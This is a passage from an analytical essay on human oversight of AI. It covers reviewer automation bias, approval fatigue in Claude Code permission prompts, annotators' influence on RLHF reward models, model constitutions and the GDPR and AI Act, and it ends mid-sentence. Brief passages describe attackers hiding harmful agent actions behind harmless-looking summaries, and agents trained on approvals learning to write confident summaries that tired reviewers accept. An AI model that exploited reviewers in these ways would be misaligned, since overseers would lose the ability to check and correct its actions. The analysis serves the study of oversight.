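This gives some support to Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a machine that outperforms them. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks than when these experiments were run. If the pattern still holds, review is more likely to reduce accuracy now than it was in 2023, but somebody would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

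Reviewers do catch bad outputs in some real settings. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, people who took over when their autonomous cars were heading for danger, and the millions of users who have easily spotted chatbots' factual errors. In each case, the person had something to compare with the machine's output, such as knowledge of the family or a view of the road.

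Reviewers might also improve if they found out when they had been wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only 10 had told participants the correct answers during the experiment, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases. When participants received both explanations of the AI's advice and the correct answers, the human–AI combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero). With explanations but no correct answers, it did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). Explanations may make bad advice more convincing to people who never learn whether it was right.

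No experiment in the collection compared otherwise similar people with and without feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The article in The Parliament Magazine also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Many reviewers cannot get good feedback on their decisions. A hiring manager sees how the applicants she hired perform, but never how the rejected ones would have performed. If she wrongly agrees with the AI's rejections, she won't learn of the mistake from later results.

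### Approving what an agent does

Reviewing is different again when the output is an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it, either by wearing users down or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

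Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, this number has the same ambiguity as the welfare office's override rate. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

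An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. A second reviewer is valuable when she catches errors that the first one misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check would have let through, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was explaining why it would no longer ask most users for permission by default. The testers also worked in an environment where a dangerous command couldn't damage anything of theirs, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own files. But real users don't seem much more careful. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt.

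The same users reject plans for whole tasks much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just want something else, but the rejections show that people who click through single commands can still exercise judgment. It makes sense to ask them less often, and about decisions on which they have an opinion.

A good plan does not guarantee good actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. A developer who approves a plan to "clean up old test files" has not necessarily agreed to delete each file the agent chooses.

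Mitchell and colleagues also worry that tired reviewers could make later systems harder to oversee. If a developer trains an agent using approvals as a sign of success, the agent may get better at writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired people approve those. The danger is plausible, and they propose tests for it, but they don't show that it has happened.

Their remedies include grouping related actions into one review, regular breaks, and planted errors, which Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest. A reviewer who misses a planted error could rest or switch tasks. They admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to evaluate staff instead of protecting them from fatigue. They also think better tools cannot compensate for review sessions that are too long.

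### Loss of skill

Reviewers can lose a skill they stop practising, and a break won't restore it as it may restore a tired reviewer's attention. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work an agent does, the less its user practises that work and the less able she is to judge the result. Newcomers may be worse off than experts, because they never acquire the skill.

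The idea goes back to Bainbridge and is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues cite, among other things, people's own reports of losing concentration and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows whether a reviewer catches fewer errors after a year in the job than at the start.

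*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though information that would have exposed the machine's mistake was available. This is evidence of automation bias, since the pilots could still fly but failed to check. The article's only support for loss of skill is a hypothetical lawyer who no longer notices missing clauses after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts.

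A direct test would follow a group of reviewers for a year or more and regularly have them do some cases without the AI. Organisations have a reason to schedule such cases anyway, because people keep a skill by using it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors reach their own diagnosis first might preserve their skills, even though it didn't improve their accuracy in the experiment. But it would also take more time per patient, and hospitals usually hope the AI will save time.

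### When checking means doing the work again

Some outputs are hard for even an alert, skilled reviewer to check. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), University of Leeds policing researchers Relins and Birks contrast narrow AI, which performs one defined task, with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

A narrow system might give a police officer a score for how well two faces match. The officer doesn't have to repeat the calculation and can instead contribute other information, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison on the day of the robbery. But when a general-purpose model summarises the evidence in a case, it does the officer's analysis for her. To find a mistake in the summary, she has to know what a correct summary would contain. Relins and Birks conclude that she must either know this already, in which case she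 didn't need the model, or redo the work it was supposed to save her.

This is too strong as a general rule, because checking work often takes much less time than doing it. Suppose a model summarises 300 pages of text messages between a woman and her former partner. If the summary gives the date of a threat and the page it came from, a police officer can check it in a minute. But if the summary leaves a threat out, the officer has no page reference to follow and would have to read all 300 pages to be sure nothing is missing. The argument is strongest for omissions, which may be the most dangerous errors in police work.

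Reviewing outputs one by one also cannot reveal some kinds of bias. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Either word may look reasonable in a single report, so an officer would see the problem only by comparing many reports, which she has no reason to do when reviewing one case.

A police force could have staff redo a random sample of summaries from scratch and compare them with the model's. This would show roughly how often the model leaves out something important and whether its language varies with ethnicity. It would not correct the summaries outside the sample, so the force would still have to decide whether the error rate was low enough to use the model. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until such evidence exists. They argue from the nature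 of the technology and did not measure how well officers check summaries.

### What a better interface changed

Faas and colleagues' study of the eight statistics tutors gives some idea of what design can do for tired or bored reviewers. After two months, the researchers changed the screen on which tutors read students' conversations with the AI learning assistant. Tutors could now filter the conversations, choose which to review, and share interesting ones with each other. At the same time, the assistant got its only update based on the tutors' comments, an instruction to give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

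Most tutors welcomed the filter because it let them concentrate on conversations that interested them, and sharing gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes. But the researchers were studying whether the work was good to do, and did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. The tutors also used the new screen for only about three weeks. A less tedious job would probably lead to more careful reviewing, but this study doesn't test that.

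The tutors also didn't agree on what counted as a mistake. One noticed having criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. A filter can't resolve that, because somebody in charge of the course had to decide how much help the assistant should give before the tutors could say when it gave too much. Experiments on reviewers also depend on an agreed standard. Scoring people on heart sounds is easy because each recording has a known diagnosis, but scoring is much harder when reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

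### When reviewers see the problem and leave it

In other cases the reviewer has all the information she needs. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on discrimination that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

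1. The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, and strongly favoured men. The "fair" models left both out.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

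The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet the AI only weakly influenced individual choices. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time.

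Automation bias is the wrong explanation for this result, because the researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender had affected each applicant's grade. Participants could choose whomever they liked, but their pay did not reward fairness, and the generic AI was slightly better at predicting performance.

Thirteen participants took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said their role was to represent their employer, and that they would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. These were volunteers making artificial choices, but their answers suggest that a better display would have made little difference, because they had seen the bias and had no instructions or incentive to correct it.

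The Polish advisers whose system sorted job seekers into three categories had even less freedom to act. According to GISWatch, an annual survey of technology and human rights, the system scored every answer in a computer-based interview from 0 to 8, and the total decided the category. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third category, which reduced their chances of getting any help.

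The staff knew something was wrong. In the government's own evaluation, cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. But staff faced pressure from some local managers, and the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Under these conditions, a low number of overrides would be almost no evidence that staff agreed with the results.

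An organisation could find out why its reviewers approve wrong outputs by planting some among real cases and asking the reviewers in confidence which outputs they think are wrong. If they miss the planted errors, they lack attention, knowledge or time. If they point out the errors in confidence but approve those outputs in the official record, they lack the authority to object or have good reason not to use it.

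The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The 2026 article on medical AI that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises lists authority separately from knowledge and time. A designer can give reviewers better information and fewer, better-timed requests, although the heart-sound experiment shows that sensible ideas may not work. A designer can also easily add an override button, but cannot stop a manager from punishing the people who press it. In Poland, a clearer screen would have helped staff see the decisions better, but the rules would still have made those decisions hard to change.

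## Do annotators' judgments set what a model aims at?

Annotators together arguably decide what a model aims at, even if none of them does so alone, because a reward model learns from thousands of labels. A requester can write "be helpful" in the instructions, but the labels determine which answers the model learns to treat as helpful.

Suppose a woman's mother refuses to move into a care home, and the woman asks a chatbot how to get her to move. Answer A lists persuasion tactics that would probably work. Answer B asks what the mother wants and suggests visiting a few homes with her. The requester, who commissions the annotation, asks ten annotators which answer is more helpful to the user, and seven choose A. Irene, one of the three who choose B, thinks the requester's question is wrong because it leaves out the mother.

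Whether Irene has any power over the model's aims depends on why the requester wanted her answer and how engineers use it.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that companies collect annotators' judgments for three different purposes and seldom say which. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. Irene should therefore pick the answer the designers would have picked, and if they later disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her label.

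Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't know. This may be a fact, as when a nurse who has worked with old people knows that pressure usually backfires. It may also be what a community believes or prefers, in which case the designers need either people who know the community well or a representative sample of its members. Ignoring good evidence is irrational, but the designers still decide what to do with it.

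Under the authority model, annotators have the standing to decide. Designers who think the annotators chose wrongly still have a reason to train the model towards that choice, much as the losing side has a reason to accept an election result. Coyne thinks annotators get this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, not just by being hired, and that the company probably has to agree to be bound by their choices.

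Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a company that pays and instructs them, just as independent agencies can supervise the governments that set them up. This is fair in principle, but an agency's authority is usually backed by law, while a company that agrees to be bound by its annotators can usually withdraw that agreement.

The purpose should affect every stage of annotation:

| Stage | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
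|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who judge as the designers do | People with relevant expertise | A representative pool, or people who know the community | A random, representative pool |
| Instructions | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this true?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to produce this?" |
| Validation | Gold labels, or agreement between annotators | Agreement between annotators | Neither | Neither |
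| Aggregation | Treat disagreement as noise | Usually treat disagreement as noise | Keep the percentages | Use a fair rule, such as majority vote |

Irene's answer therefore counts as an error if the company wants annotators to extend its own judgment, as information if it wants evidence from them, and as a losing vote if they have authority. Annotators would have power over the design only in the last case.

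### InstructGPT and Anthropic's crowdworkers

Two projects from 2022 show how much these choices can differ. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the clearest case of extension. Its developers, Long Ouyang and colleagues, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what leading developers disclose about their models, reports that Ouyang's team hired 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took tests in which they flagged sensitive content and ranked sample answers. Coyne reports that agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate.

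Irene could have disagreed with the researchers on one test question in five and still met the standard. But she would have fallen short if a third of the questions concerned people affected by an answer other than the user, and she disagreed on all of them. An annotator can pass a test like this more easily with scattered disagreements than with a consistent objection to something the test often covers.

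The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator could therefore favour an answer at one stage and mark it down at the other without changing her mind about it.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their workers more freedom, mostly letting them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The researchers hoped to benefit from diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd, which is why Coyne classes the project as evidence. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not screen them for agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

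Irene would probably have kept her job there, and she could have decided that helping someone pressure her mother isn't helpful. But the researchers decided how to use her judgment. They collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, Chalkidis explains, they asked workers to provoke harmful answers and then choose the *more* harmful of two, so that engineers could train the model away from it. A worker's choice could therefore push the model towards an answer in the helpfulness project and away from it in the harmlessness project.

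The researchers also set the balance between the two aims afterwards, by changing how much weight each set of labels received. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the helpfulness labels might favour a clear explanation and the harmlessness labels a refusal. The weighting, which no worker chose, determines which response the model learns to give.

Neither project followed one model of the annotator's role consistently. OpenAI asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which makes sense if annotators are supplying evidence but not if they are imitating the researchers. Anthropic wanted workers' independent judgment but ran a Slack channel about hard cases, where researchers' opinions could influence them. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

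Vague instructions cause a related problem. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. If annotators apply different standards, their labels mix several kinds of judgment, and engineers can't separate them later. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators often agree so little.

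When in doubt, workers who need the money may guess what the requester wants. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in research on workers in the Global South for *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation. In the fieldwork in Venezuela, workers likewise wrote each other guides on staying with the majority. Munir and colleagues add that the standard agreement statistics give requesters an incentive to drop people like Irene.

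### From ten choices to a score

Suppose the requester keeps all ten annotators. To train a reward model on their choices, engineers commonly use a formula that Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

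The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Engineers adjust the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Seven out of ten chose A, so the best fit gives A a probability of 0.7. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

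Now suppose that the requester screened out Irene and the other two dissenters before the task began. All seven remaining annotators choose A, so the best-fitting probability is 1, which the sigmoid function only approaches as the gap becomes infinite. The effect shows up in the penalty that training tries to minimise, which is larger the less probable the model made the annotators' choices:

| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance of choosing A | Penalty with all ten annotators | Penalty with only the seven |
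|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.93 | 4.85 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 6.11 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.27 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 98% | 12.18 | 0.13 |

With all ten annotators, the penalty is lowest when the gap is 0.85 and rises on either side, since a reward model that predicts A with near certainty is badly wrong about the three dissenters. With only the seven who chose A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, the gap stays finite because engineers eventually stop training and the model also has to fit many other comparisons, but no disagreement about this pair limits it. Majority voting has the same effect if engineers replace the ten choices with a single label, "A", even though they hired and paid the three dissenters.

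Keeping the dissenters in the data doesn't guarantee them much influence over the finished model either. The last step of RLHF rewards the model for high scores but penalises it for drifting from the original model, and engineers choose the penalty's weight, λ. In an idealised case, A and B are the only possible answers, the original model gives each half the time, and training finds the best solution. The final odds of A over B are then e^((r_A − r_B)/λ), where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores.

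If λ is 1, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as among the annotators. If λ is 0.1, they are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so users would almost never see B even though three out of ten annotators preferred it. By setting λ, the engineers decided how much the annotators' 0.85 would affect the model's answers.

The formula can't represent Irene's objection, whatever λ is. It uses only the difference between two scores, so her choice can show that she ranked B above A but not that both answers were bad, let alone that "helpful to the user" was the wrong thing to ask. Engineers who see that she chose B will conclude that she found it more helpful to the daughter, which isn't what she thinks.

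Researchers often discard weak preferences too. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties but dropped the ties before training the reward model. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where workers expressed only the weakest preference.

A written explanation would preserve more of Irene's view. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to judge whether short texts were fair, and to explain which parts of their background and which words in the text had shaped their judgment. The workers gave detailed reasons and often admitted uncertainty. A session with only two rounds of judging took them 32 minutes on average, which would be expensive for a company that needs thousands of labels. The researchers had already chosen fairness as the criterion. A worker could have written that it was the wrong criterion, but somebody would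 still have had to read the comment and act on it.

### When different annotators give different models

There is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters. In *Position*, which questions whether RLHF data contain real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of how harmful chatbot prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They looked for annotators who gave clearly different ratings to prompts with similar meanings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

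Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a company that kept the inconsistent annotators might train a more permissive model than one that filtered them out. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train models on both sets of labels, so their study doesn't show whether filtering would improve the model.

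This is evidence against the view that annotators merely record what the requester wants. If all of them did that successfully, removing some of them would hardly change the verdicts. But it also shows how much the verdicts depend on whoever filters the annotators, since the researchers changed nearly one in five without asking any annotator to reconsider.

Some ratings hardly seem to reflect a view. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, a user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. In the harm data, an annotator gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded prompt that asked for much the same thing.

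Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They concluded that in 25 cases the annotator probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had made one up on the spot. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind that day. The researchers chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions can't be generalized to all annotation.

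Carelessness probably explains some of this inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among people who pass attention checks, and that annotators' demographics and politics hardly predict it. A company therefore couldn't solve the problem by hiring a different kind of person. Collecting more labels might not help either, since errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out.

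Annotators can also matter because principles are too vague to settle every case. Buyl and colleagues studied two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness data, published by Bai and colleagues. They took 21 principles from an experiment in publicly drafted constitutions and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answer in each pair followed each principle better. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so the annotator's choice showed which principle she put first. In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful or protecting free speech.

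Even where no principles conflicted, annotators went against them in 28.9% of cases on Anthropic's data and 14.4% on the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The researchers picked the principles afterwards, so the annotators were not working from them, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some. Some of the 28.9% is no doubt carelessness, but some may come from people like Irene, who had a reason the principles didn't include.

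Buyl and colleagues then asked whether annotators' priorities survive training. They compared rankings of the principles on a scale where 0% means the same order as the annotators' and 100% means the reverse. A random order would score about 50%. For Anthropic's data, their results were:

| Model family | Reward model | Language model before RLHF | Language model after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14% | 69% | 71% |
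| Mistral-7B | 21% | 39% | 44% |

The reward models picked up the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models, which users would talk to, ended up no closer to those priorities than they started. The researchers tested two small language models by asking them which of two answers was better, instead of studying the answers they wrote. A company with more data and better methods might do much better. Still, annotators' priorities don't necessarily carry over from a reward model to the finished product.

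### Influence without knowledge

Annotators can therefore affect a model without meaning to and without ever finding out. Whether this amounts to power is debatable, because power over the design is an ability, and people can normally use an ability when they want to. The annotator who rated "Hello" at 10 and then at 100 could affect the model but had essentially no ability to choose how.

Intention can't be the whole test, though. A better test is what people could do with their influence if they knew about it. A few rich families who buy summer houses in a village may drive up rents without meaning to, but they still seem to have power there, because they could sell or rent to locals if the villagers told them what was happening.

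By this test, OpenAI's annotators in 2022 had very little power. If they had learned how their labels worked and started marking down answers that ignored people like the mother, they would have departed from their instructions and the researchers' rankings. Anthropic's workers had somewhat more power. If most of them had decided that it isn't helpful to pressure an elderly parent, the selection rules would not have removed them, and the reward model would have learned their meaning of "helpful".

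But they could have used this power only together, and only as long as the researchers did not alter the labels. A single voter also has little influence, but voters know what the election is about, can campaign, and see who won. Annotators often work alone, under confidentiality agreements, on a model whose final behaviour they cannot trace to anything they did. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, they have a little causal power and almost no epistemic access.

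Whether annotators intended their influence makes no difference to the people who use the model. If careless ratings make a chatbot more likely to explain how to defeat a reactor's safety systems, the danger is the same as if the annotators had intended that result.

It matters how a company describes the source of its model's values. Coyne warns of "misattribution", in which a company presents annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping much of the control for itself. This resembles the agency laundering that Rubel, Castro and Pham describe, since responsibility for the model's outputs seems to pass to people who had little say in them. Ouyang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing that their model reflected the preferences of a specific group of people, not "human values" in general. Chalkidis finds that, of the developers surveyed, Anthropic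 has been the most persistent in describing its work as alignment with human values.

### AI feedback and written aims

Developers have since begun to set much of what a model aims at in documents they write themselves, rather than through annotators' labels. AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of annotators, made this possible. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI in 2022. The company writes a list of principles, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and engineers use these judgments to train the next model. In the early version, the judging model saw one randomly chosen principle at a time.

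AI feedback is much cheaper than human annotation, and Coyne cites early research in which it performed about as well or better on benchmarks. It also gives designers more control. An instruction such as "avoid harm" is so general that annotators have to decide most of what it means, while a detailed constitution includes many of the designers' preferences. The judging model exercises the remaining discretion, based on what it learned from its training text about how people use words like "cruel" or "respectful".

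Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes the model's behaviour. They credit outside reviewers and list several Claude models as authors. According to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank responses. The constitution relies more on general principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with biological weapons.

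OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again on October 29. The October version, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers who build on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

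According to the same summary, "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. As written, this is very close to what Irene wanted, since the mother is affected. But the people who write the Spec made the change, and they could remove it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes who those people are. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The company also says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, so outsiders have some influence, but they can only make suggestions. An annotator who works for a vendor would presumably have to submit her suggestion like any other outsider.

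Written aims have one clear advantage over the labels of 2022, which is that readers can object to a specific sentence in the Spec. They can't do this when the criterion is spread across thousands of annotators' judgments. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and that people could not debate where the boundaries should be if the only rule were to be helpful and safe. This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but publishing them doesn't in itself give people a say in what they are.

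A written rule can still leave a lot undecided. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October version of the Spec with its predecessor and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Overall, Mowshowitz finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects.

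Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 still mention data workers who choose between outputs, rate them and test the models for weaknesses. But Chalkidis, whose survey runs to 2025, found no further information from OpenAI about how it chose annotators for GPT-4 and later models. So outsiders can't tell how much the labels still influence the models, or whether the companies still screen annotators for agreement.

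Munir and colleagues describe a shift in annotators' work from writing labels to checking labels that a machine has suggested. Annotators who check labels are prone to the same automation bias as reviewers. When a model produces millions of training examples, people can only check a sample. These annotators have less influence over a model's aims than Bai's crowdworkers had, because the machine proposes an answer before they see the question.

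### When designers should decide

Coyne thinks annotators' authority should have limits. Some questions, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, have no correct answer. Because the company owns the product and its reputation depends on how the product talks to people, Coyne concludes that the company may settle matters of style itself, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. Newspapers also choose their own house style, and few readers think they should have a say in it.

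A second argument concerns responsibility. A company that follows its annotators because they are experts or represent the public has at least some excuse when the model causes harm, but it keeps all the responsibility if annotators only extend the designers' judgment. Critics who dislike OpenAI's screening of annotators in 2022 should concede that the screening made it easier to know whom to blame for InstructGPT's values.

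This argument is weaker than the one about style. Designers don't have to make every choice for responsibility to be clear. A company that agreed to follow a representative panel could still answer for setting up the panel and for how it then trained the model. If the company had written the panel's questions, blaming the panel for choosing badly would be a poor excuse.

For other kinds of questions, Coyne recommends giving annotators a larger role. Judging whether a dose of medicine is correct requires evidence from people who know, and judging whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song requires evidence about a community's standards. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, Coyne prefers giving annotators authority. That example is unconvincing because the question has a factual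 answer, which a representative panel might vote to withhold. The case for authority is stronger where people disagree about values, such as how to weigh the mother's wishes against the daughter's.

Coyne therefore proposes that companies divide annotation into separate tasks, each with its own people, instructions and checks. This would be an improvement, because companies would have to say whether they wanted Irene's obedience, her knowledge or her vote. It would cost more, and it would leave open how to weigh one value against another. Coyne suggests settling that by asking again which of the three models fits.

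Somebody also has to decide which questions are matters of style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October Model Spec drops most of OpenAI's rules on style, which suggests that the company now sees tone as a minor matter. If a chatbot flatters an anxious user, its designers may think it has a pleasant tone, while her family may think it is harming her. If the designers decide which kind of question this is, they can classify it as a matter of style before any annotator sees it.

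## Does the law give overseers authority, or only require their presence?

If designers can classify a question as a matter of style before annotators see it, annotators have a say only as long as the company allows it. Reviewers may be no better off, as staff in Poland's job centres found when local managers forbade overrides. A law could give overseers authority that their employer can't take back. Whether it does depends on who must oversee the system, what they may change, what training and time they get, and whether anything protects them when they say no.

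### The word "solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. National law can allow further exceptions, with its own safeguards. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that nobody knows what makes this intervention valuable, since the human who steps in may have little power to correct anything.

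If software stops a woman's welfare payments and nobody looks at her file, she can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that are *solely* automated. But the office can reply that the decision wasn't solely automated if a caseworker clicked "approve", even without opening the file. Green objected in 2022 that this wording, read literally, gives the office an incentive to employ someone who approves decisions without reviewing them.

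In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made that reply much harder to make. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), a Swedish union lawyer explains that a decision can therefore count as automated even though a person took part, if that person had no qualitative effect on the outcome. An employer who promotes whomever the software ranks highest may be breaking the law even if a manager signs every promotion. Appeal judges in Amsterdam had taken a similar view of Uber earlier in 2023, deciding that the staff who reviewed its deactivations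 of drivers played only a symbolic part.

Courts now need a way to tell symbolic review from real review. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the question had found that lenders refused almost everyone with a low score. Like any approval rate, this refusal rate is ambiguous, because careful lenders would also follow an accurate score almost every time. A company accused of rubber-stamping would have better evidence if it could show how its reviewers handled errors planted to test them.

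The judgment helps borrowers more than it helps reviewers. Article 22 gives its right to the person affected by the decision, so a bank clerk can't use it to demand more time or the power to approve a loan. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the article itself doesn't require training or a minimum review time, and it doesn't protect the reviewer's job. A bank could comply by giving the clerk real influence over the decision, or it could remove her from the process and try to rely on the applicant's consent.

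### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses the overseer directly. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems and are divided between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. Systems that carry out an employer's functions, such as hiring and dismissal, are generally high-risk. OnLabor notes an exception for systems that don't significantly affect the human task, such as those that only do preparatory work for it. So here too a company can gain by describing a person as the one who decides, although the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

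Article 14 is about how providers design the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes:

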